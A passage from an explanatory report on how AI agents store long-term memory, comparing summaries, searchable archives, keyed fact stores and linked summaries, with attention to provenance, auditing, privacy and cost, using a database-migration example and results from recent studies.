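| What did the summary leave out? | The rule about approving deletions and the reason for the MongoDB veto | The memory can't settle it |
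| Which later actions did it influence? | The retry setting, if a rerun without the sentence gives a different limit | The same test works, but can't show whether the setting was a mistake |

Even if the original conversation is lost, an auditor can still test whether a sentence in the summary influenced the agent, because the agent acted on the summary. With a log of the agent's actions and a copy of its context at the time, the auditor can remove the sentence and rerun the step to see whether the action changes.

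### Why a check needs the source

Every faithfulness metric compares a summary with its source. Metrics that use a human-written reference still need the source, because somebody has to read it to write the reference.

A better judge model can't make up for a missing source. If Dana sets the limit at 5 in one conversation and at 7 in another, and a model summarises both as "Dana set the limit at 5", a check that sees only the summary has to give the same verdict on both, so it is wrong about one of them.

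An auditor can sometimes check the summary against outside evidence. They can look for the backup on the old system, and the retry limit may appear in a settings file. This tests whether a claim is true rather than whether the conversation supports it, which is often good enough. But the approval rule existed only in the conversation, and nothing in the summary would prompt an auditor to ask Dana about it.

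Comparing each summary with the previous one is a poor substitute for comparing it with the original. If the original gives a limit of 7 and the previous summary says 5, a new summary that repeats the 5 would pass, while one that restored the 7 would fail. The previous summary can also be wrong about when an event happened or whether it was planned, uncertain or done. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) tracked these errors in timing and status through repeated rewriting. With Gemma 4 31B, 8.4% of memories had the wrong timing and 15.8% the wrong status when first written. By the fourth round, the rates were 69.7% and 78.1%. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase.

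Keeping the source makes it possible to audit a summarised memory, but the audit can still miss facts that the summary omitted. In tests on clinical notes, the best methods for finding omissions missed most of them.

### Checking a memory against itself

An agent could also check each new memory against its existing ones and reject any that conflict with them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, tested what happens when an agent keeps reading and adding to its own records. Their store, which never deleted anything, began with ten records of a figure for an invented company. In the main test, nine of the ten had one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, a model read eight randomly chosen records, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the store.

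The stores usually ended up either almost clean or almost entirely false. Most records were false at the end of 79% of the 220 runs, and only 3.6% of runs finished with between 31% and 51% false records. Small differences at the start could decide the outcome. In two runs with the same Gemma model, seven of the first eight records it read were false. In one run it answered correctly anyway, and the store ended up 6.9% false. In the other it repeated the error, and the store ended up 99.4% false. That second store still held one true record among 160, but an auditor with only the store would have had no reason to prefer it.

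The researchers then added a gate that favoured answers agreeing with the majority. The gate helped or made no difference when the store began mostly correct. When the store began mostly false, the gate rejected corrections, and every model's store ended up about 99.3% false. Marking where each record came from changed the outcome only when the marks were related to whether the records were true.

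Adding records known to be true helped, especially early on. When 15 such records were added at the start, false records took over in 20% of runs, compared with 40% when the same number were added at the end and 47% when none were added. These rates come from only 15 runs each, but adding the records early also worked better in a repeat with 220 runs per schedule. This is a good reason to check a memory soon after the agent writes it, before later memories build on any mistake in it.

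The percentages don't transfer to real agents. Most of the tests used invented facts, and models copied false records less often when the facts were real. The random choice of records also mattered. When the store began with one false record in ten, false records took over in 53% of runs with random selection but only 3% with a similarity search.

### What a provenance record should hold

A provenance record gives the auditor a route from a stored sentence back to its sources and forward to its uses. For the retry limit, it might look like this:

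| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sources | Message 41, from Dana, 1 March |
| Time of writing | 3 March, 16:20 |
| Writer | The summarising model and the prompt it used |
| Version | First summary, with no earlier version |
| Validity | In force since 1 March, no end date |
| Later uses | Read on 10 March, just before the agent set the limit to 5 |

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) of ways to trace what agents do, recommends much the same contents, plus a confidence level and a description of how the model transformed the source. *Always-On Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) of agents with lasting memory, also recommends recording who authorised the agent to act on the memory, which users and tasks it applies to, and which decisions depended on it.

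Some recent designs partly support auditing. In *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), each item has a type of origin (such as a document, a dialogue or the agent's own inference), a creation time that can't be changed, and a pointer to its evidence. The pointer may lead through other summaries, so it is useful only if every link in the chain still works. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a system that stores the full history in unalterable pages of about 1,000 tokens. As soon as a page is full, the system writes summary entries and links them to that page, so every summary has a source.

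Even perfect links don't show that a summary is right. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that following its links recovers exactly the recorded sources, provided the archive still holds them. By design, the proof doesn't cover whether the model extracted the facts correctly. In Dana's case, the link would lead to message 41, but someone would still have to read it and notice that it gives a different number.

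Wang and colleagues explain why more detailed logging can't close this gap. Software can log that a model read message 41 and then wrote a sentence, but a person or another model has to judge whether the message supports the sentence. A citation written by the agent is only the agent's own claim of support. Logs also can't directly record how the sentence influenced the agent, because that depends on what the agent would have done without it. They therefore advise developers with a limited budget to keep fairly ordinary logs and spend the money on rerunning steps and careful labelling.

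### When one sentence has several sources

Links work best when each sentence restates one message. Summaries often combine several messages in one sentence, and a link to only one of them may miss evidence that the sentence needs.

Liu and Zhao examined 400 memories that language models had written from the conversations in LoCoMo and HaluMem. They compared each memory with the passages the model had cited for it, then also with as many as 12 other passages from earlier in the history. The cited passages alone were not enough to support 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51.0% of the HaluMem ones. For about 60% of these, the extra passages supplied the missing support, so the memory was sound and only its citations were incomplete. An auditor who relied only on the citations would have rejected many correct memories.

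Between 17% and 21% of all the memories remained unsupported. The search may have missed some evidence, but some memories also combined true facts into an unsupported claim. In one example, the history records that Sharon Brown hopes to set up a sports academy and, separately, that she has a supportive social network. In the stored memory, she is actively building the academy with her network's support. A summary of Dana's project could make the same mistake by stating that the team chose PostgreSQL because the hosting contract doesn't cover MongoDB. Both facts are in the conversation, but nobody gave the contract as the reason for the choice.

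Language-model judges were bad at catching unsupported memories. Liu and Zhao had three models decide which memories to accept, and the models accepted roughly 60% to 90% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and method. When Gemma saw more of the history, it accepted more of the correct memories with incomplete citations (95.5%, up from 58.0%), but also more of the unsupported ones (76.9%, up from 66.7%). Related facts apparently make an invented connection look plausible. In a separate test with invalid memories, replacing the related passages with irrelevant ones cut wrong acceptances from 65–88% to 0–10%.

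Breaking each memory into more points to check can also make a judge reject valid memories. When the judges had to confirm four additional points, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, while Qwen's barely changed. Language models also produced most of the labels behind the main results, although people who reviewed a sample of these labels agreed with 96% of them.

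Some deletion methods link each sentence to everything the model read. Doing the same here would leave fewer gaps, but an auditor might then have to search about 180 messages for the one about retries.

### How often memory systems support audits

Audit support is uncommon, according to two surveys from June 2026. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the operations they deal with, and a work could count towards several:

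| Operation | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving memories | 269 | 62% |
| Writing memories | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing how the agent used them | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Undoing decisions based on a bad memory | 27 | 6% |

These figures probably overstate how much attention auditing gets, because the researchers searched specifically for work on auditing, deletion and related topics. Works that cover auditing also don't necessarily offer an effective method. Ding and colleagues identify summarising as a common point of failure, since it can merge many events with known sources into one text with no known source. Interest is growing, however, with the share of works covering auditing, forgetting or undoing rising from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

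Wang and colleagues examined a subset of 71 works more closely. All seven memory systems they rated kept at least some information about what the agent wrote and retrieved, but none fully supported handling conflicts or checking memories against evidence. The tools that fully supported checking came from security research. They track how information flows through an agent while it runs, so they can show how the agent used a memory in that session but not the memory's whole history.

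The seven systems are mostly older ones, such as MemGPT and Mem0, and don't include the page-based design above. Wang and colleagues also rated them without an independent second rater. Still, they found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to action, so a developer who claims to support audits has no standard way to prove it. They also found little sign that the systems protect their logs against later changes, which matters when the company running the agent also keeps the log and has an interest in the audit's findings.

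### Storage and privacy

Storing the original text is cheap. At about four characters per token, a million-token history takes roughly four megabytes, less than many photographs. Images, large tool outputs and the saved states needed for reruns take more space. Paying people to check whether sources support claims will probably cost more than storing the text.

Privacy is the stronger objection, because an archive contains everything people told the agent, including private details a summary would have dropped. Ding and colleagues also point out that a log nobody can alter conflicts with a person's request to delete something from it. A system can follow provenance links to delete the message and whatever the agent wrote from it, but an auditor can then no longer check those facts.

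The case for keeping the originals is strong when an agent can delete customer records. Dana's team could store them where the agent can't read them, limit access to auditors, and delete them once the migration is finished and any disputes are settled. A much shorter retention period may be better for a chatbot that is used for intimate conversations and takes no important actions. In either case, the system should check each summary against the originals before they are deleted and store the result with the summary.

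## Which memory designs keep individual facts, and at what cost?

An archive of the original messages keeps individual facts best, and searching it takes far less work than rereading the whole history. A store of separate facts is easier to update, and a summary that points back to the originals gives the system less text to search. But with either of these, a fact can be hard or impossible to find if the model left it out when writing the memory.

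### Searching the original messages

An archive with search works in three steps:

1. The system cuts the conversation into short passages and stores them unchanged, with the speaker and date. This takes no language model.
2. When a question comes up, a search ranks the passages. Keyword search looks for the question's words and gives rare words more weight. Similarity search compares embeddings, so it can match "try again" with "retry".
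3. The agent reads the few highest-ranked passages and answers from them.

If the search finds Dana's message about retries, the agent sees the 7 exactly as she wrote it, but the search is the step most likely to fail.

In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) measured how much the search method matters compared with the form of the stored text. They stored the LoCoMo conversations as original three-turn passages, as extracted facts, or as one summary per session. GPT-5-mini then answered 1,540 questions, reading five stored entries for each. They compared three search methods, including a combined search in which a language model picked the best five entries from the results of the other two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

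| Stored text | Similarity search | Keyword search | Combined search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 77.9 | 59.2 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 72.2 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Session summaries | 70.1 | 62.7 | 73.3 |

Original passages did best with two of the three search methods, even though five session summaries cover far more of a conversation than five short passages. The stored form makes a difference of 13 points in the keyword column, though Yuan and colleagues put the difference at only 3 to 8 points and conclude that the search method matters much more. They also count an error as a search failure when the stored text never contained the necessary detail, so their results can't separate poor searching from facts lost when the memory was written.

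An found that original passages beat extracted facts by 16 to 22 points, and tested whether the lost wording explained the gap. Randomly deleting four-fifths of the tokens in each passage lowered accuracy on LoCoMo from 43.9% to 9.0%. Storing extracted facts alongside the original passages made no clear difference (42.5%), so the harm came from replacing the original text. Extracted facts made each question cheaper to answer, but the cost per thousand correct answers was nearly the same, at $11.90 for facts and $12.50 for passages.

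A search can miss a message that is in the archive if nothing in the question matches it. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) tested questions that didn't name the fact they were about. Even with every fact in memory, ordinary search rules succeeded only 31% to 42% of the time, compared with about 31% for picking at random. Similarly, an agent about to clear out old records may never search for a rule about approval. Keeping standing instructions in a separate list that the agent always sees avoids this problem.

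Retrieval also returns old statements alongside new ones, and retrieving more of the archive can make this worse. In a test by Poikarayil and colleagues, a small model's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the retrieved text grew from 64 to 512 tokens. The retrieved text always included the newest statement, but most of the errors came on questions where it also included an outdated version.

### Separate facts under keys

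In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) propose a store that looks facts up by an exact address instead of searching for similar text. They also ran the test with 2,000 drug facts.

Each record has a subject, a relation, a value and its provenance. For the retry limit, the subject would be "import program", the relation "retry limit", the value "7" and the provenance "message 41, from Dana, 1 March". A hash function turns the subject and relation into a key, a string of characters that serves as the record's address. The same words always produce the same key, and different words produce a completely different one. Answering a question takes four steps:

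1. A small language model works out which subject and relation the question is about.
2. A program computes the key from them.
3. The database returns the record at that address or reports that there is none.
4. A larger model writes the answer from the record.

This helps most when many facts look alike. Zahn and Chana wrote 40 short texts in ten groups of four. Texts in each group were nearly identical but gave different values, such as results from different trials of the same cancer drug. Similarity search ranked the right text first only 20% of the time, no better than guessing within the group. Adding key comparison raised this to 100%.

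The key has to include the details that distinguish the facts. A key containing only the drug and the measurement would be the same for every trial, so all the results would have the same address. A keyword search for the year of the trial might also have found the right text.

Near-identical facts may be a fairly narrow problem. On Zahn and Chana's main collection of drug facts, ordinary similarity search answered every question correctly at every size from 10 to 10,000 facts, as did the keyed store. *What Should an Agent Remember?* examined 319 failures of an agent with limited memory and found that all of them involved facts the agent had already discarded, and none involved a similar fact outranking the right one.

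The keyed store's other results depend on how people ask:

| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Clearly worded questions | 100% |
| Unusually worded questions | 80% |
| Questions that need two facts, keyed store | 78.9% (15 of 19) |
| Questions that need two facts, all 500 facts in the prompt | 31.6% (6 of 19) |

The failures with unusual wording occurred because the small model gave the relation a different name from the one in the stored record, which led to the wrong address. The lead on two-step questions is large, but with 19 questions the 95% confidence interval for the store's score runs from about 57% to 92%.

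Zahn and Chana put the cost at $0.002 per question, 252 times less than sending the model 7,000 facts each time. That ratio is based on paying full price for the same facts on every question. Some providers discount recently processed text by 90%, which would reduce the ratio to about 25. Searching an archive also avoids sending every fact each time.

### Getting facts into the store

The drug facts already had a fixed subject, relation and value, so these tests show little about how the design handles ordinary conversation. In Zahn and Chana's example, "we decided against Redis" (a data-storage program) is stored as a record with the subject "caching technology", the relation "vetoed" and the value "Redis". If the model later searches for what the team "rejected", it will compute a different key and find nothing.

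Models that extract facts from text are likely to name the same relation inconsistently quite often. In *Attention Is Not Retention*, Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026) report that models used consistent names only 40% to 70% of the time. For example, a model might store "likes Python" one time and "favorite language is Python" another. When a fact changed, the share of corrections that cleanly replaced the old value ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers recommend a fixed list of relation names and a linked chain of versions for each fact.

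A fixed list helps with settings such as the retry limit but less with reasons and conditions. "Dana vetoed MongoDB because the hosting contract does not cover it" needs at least two records and a link between them. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a woman writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown, but the retrieved memories have her writing "during certain visits to places". Asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the model answers "maybe" instead of no. The hometown condition could still be recovered from elsewhere in the store, but the search didn't return it.

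Extraction, like summarising, selects what to keep before anyone knows the question. It missed many facts in the *HaluMem* tests by Chen and colleagues, although the extractor that Kang and colleagues trained missed few.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, measured what extraction costs and saves. They compared facts extracted and searched with Mem0 against giving GPT-5-mini the whole history:

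| Test | Extracted facts | Whole history |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 57.7% | 92.9% |
| LongMemEval | 49.0% | 82.4% |
| PersonaMem v2 (users' habits and preferences) | 62.5% | 69.8% |

Extracting the facts from a history of about 100,000 tokens cost 4.4 cents, and each question then cost about 0.13 cents. Reading the full history cost 2.9 cents per question at full price. When the discount for repeated text lowered that price, the fact store became cheaper after about ten questions. The study didn't test searching the original passages, which would need no extraction.

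Storing extracted facts can work better than storing passages when each fact matches exactly one record. An's test used planted facts of this kind and questions that combined two or three of them. The fact store passed 81% of these questions, compared with about 25% for the passage stores in the same system. The advantage disappeared on the ordinary conversations in LoCoMo and LongMemEval.

### A summary that points to the original

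A summary can also serve as an index for finding the right original text. Losing a detail from the summary then does less harm. If an entry records only that Dana set a retry limit, the agent can follow the link to the original and read the number.

Lewis (2026), in *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory*, tested this on one developer's history of 14,340 exchanges with a coding agent. The method works as follows:

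1. A small model writes one or two sentences about what an exchange accomplished, adds one specific technical detail, and assigns it to up to three topics.
2. A program adds the names of any files mentioned and a link to the original exchange.
3. The system searches the condensed entries but returns the original exchange.

The searchable text averaged 38 tokens per exchange, down from 371. A thousand exchanges would take about 39,000 tokens in this form, compared with 407,000 in the original.

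Lewis ran 201 searches and scored them by the position of the first fully relevant result. A search scores 1 if that result comes first, ½ if it comes second and ⅓ if it comes third, and the final score is the average over all searches.

| Text searched | Best score |
|---|---|
| Original, keyword search | 0.745 |
| Original, similarity search | 0.645 |
| Condensed, similarity search | 0.717 |
| Keyword search of the original plus similarity search of the condensed text | 0.759 |

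Condensing lowered the average relevance of keyword search results in all 20 comparisons. A plausible reason is that only 27% of each exchange's rarest words survived, and the losses included error messages and file paths. However, Lewis reports that searches rarely used such terms, and 96.8% of the words in the searches still appeared somewhere in the condensed entries. Similarity search showed no significant loss in any of its 20 comparisons.

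The scores are less certain than they look. The best condensed score is the highest of 40 setups and the best combined score is the highest of 63, while the best original score is the highest of only four, so the first two are more likely to be high by chance. Five small language models did most of the grading, and their grades barely agreed (kappa 0.175). The models were given at most 1,500 characters of an original exchange, which may have lowered its grade. Lewis didn't test whether an agent works better with this memory.

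### Opening the original only when necessary

Reading the original every time is slow, and unnecessary when the summary already contains the answer. TierMem, the system of linked summaries and unalterable pages in *From Lossy to Verified*, therefore retrieves summary entries first. A small trained model called a router then predicts whether they are enough to answer the question. If not, the system opens the pages linked to those entries and, if necessary, searches the rest of the archive up to a fixed limit.

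| Method | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Input tokens per LoCoMo question | Seconds per LoCoMo question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 67.8% | 260 | 1.2 |
| Router decides | 85.1% | 75.2% | 3,980 | 6.8 |
| Originals only | 87.3% | 80.8% | 7,398 | 17.2 |

On LoCoMo, the router recovered most of the accuracy that summaries lost while using about 46% fewer tokens than the originals. The paper reports a 54.1% reduction, but that figure excludes the 584 tokens the router reads. On LongMemEval, the router recovered only a little over half of the lost accuracy. On questions about facts that had changed, it scored 74.4%, slightly below the summaries alone (75.6%) and well below the originals (84.6%).

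Of the questions that the system looked up in the originals, it answered 81.7% correctly when it opened linked pages first, compared with 77.5% when it searched the whole archive.

The main weakness is that the router has to detect missing facts in summaries that may read well. It caught about 72% of the LoCoMo questions that were answerable from the originals but not from the summaries. The gap is easy to detect when a summary has "her home country" in place of "Sweden" and the question asks for the country. But if Dana's approval rule is missing from every summary entry, the router has no evidence that the rule exists, and no relevant entry links to it.

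TierMem can also save what it finds in the originals as new linked summary entries. After two rounds of such updates, the number of LoCoMo questions it answered from summaries alone rose from 932 to 1,224 out of 1,540, with no loss of overall accuracy. But the researchers used the same questions each time, so new questions would probably benefit less.

### The designs compared

The last column describes compaction that discards the original messages.

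| | Archive with search | Separate facts under keys | Summary as an index | Plain summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | Every word remains, but the search can miss it | Exact if the model stored the fact and names it consistently | Exact if an entry leads to the right original | Only what the summariser kept |
| **Updating** | Easy to add a new value, but old ones remain and need dates | Easy to replace one record or give it an end date | New entries are easy to add, but old ones need correcting | The model rewrites text and may damage other facts |
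| **Deletion** | Remove the message, though others may reveal the same fact | Also remove every record based on the message | Also rewrite the linked entries | The model has to edit the fact out and may leave traces |
| **Audit** | Read the original | Possible only if the source text still exists | Follow the link and read the original | Usually impossible |
| **Cost of writing** | No model calls | At least one model call per session, often more | Regular model calls for short entries | One model call per compaction |
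| **Cost of reading** | A search and several passages | Two short model calls | A search, plus the original when needed | No search, but the summary stays in the context window |

The designs can also be combined. Dana's team could archive every message, put the retry limit and other settings in a small keyed store, and keep the approval rule on a list that the agent always sees. The keyed store would then hold only facts that fit it well, and the archive would still have whatever the extraction missed.

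### When a plain summary is enough

If the whole history fits comfortably in the context window, the agent may not need a summary. GPT-5-mini scored 92.9% on LoCoMo by reading the full conversations, which averaged 16,000 tokens. A weaker model may benefit less from seeing the full history. On the much longer histories in LongMemEval, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 48.2% with the full history in context, about the same as GPT-5-mini with extracted facts.

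For longer histories, whether to compress them depends on what the agent will need. Colaco and Lahjouji argue that compression works well for tasks with simple answers, such as sorting a text into a category or giving the gist of repetitive prose, but not for tasks that need exact values or combine several facts.

A plain summary is therefore a reasonable choice for a coding session in which the project's files already record most of the progress. Giving agents a file of their full history didn't improve their scores on such work. A plain summary is also enough for a casual conversation where the assistant needs only the general subject and can ask again about anything else.

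A summary alone isn't enough when a mistake would be hard to reverse or when someone may later need to check what people said. Both are true of Dana's migration once the agent starts deleting customer records. The agent can still work from a summary most of the time, as long as the system keeps the original messages and the agent checks them before deleting anything.
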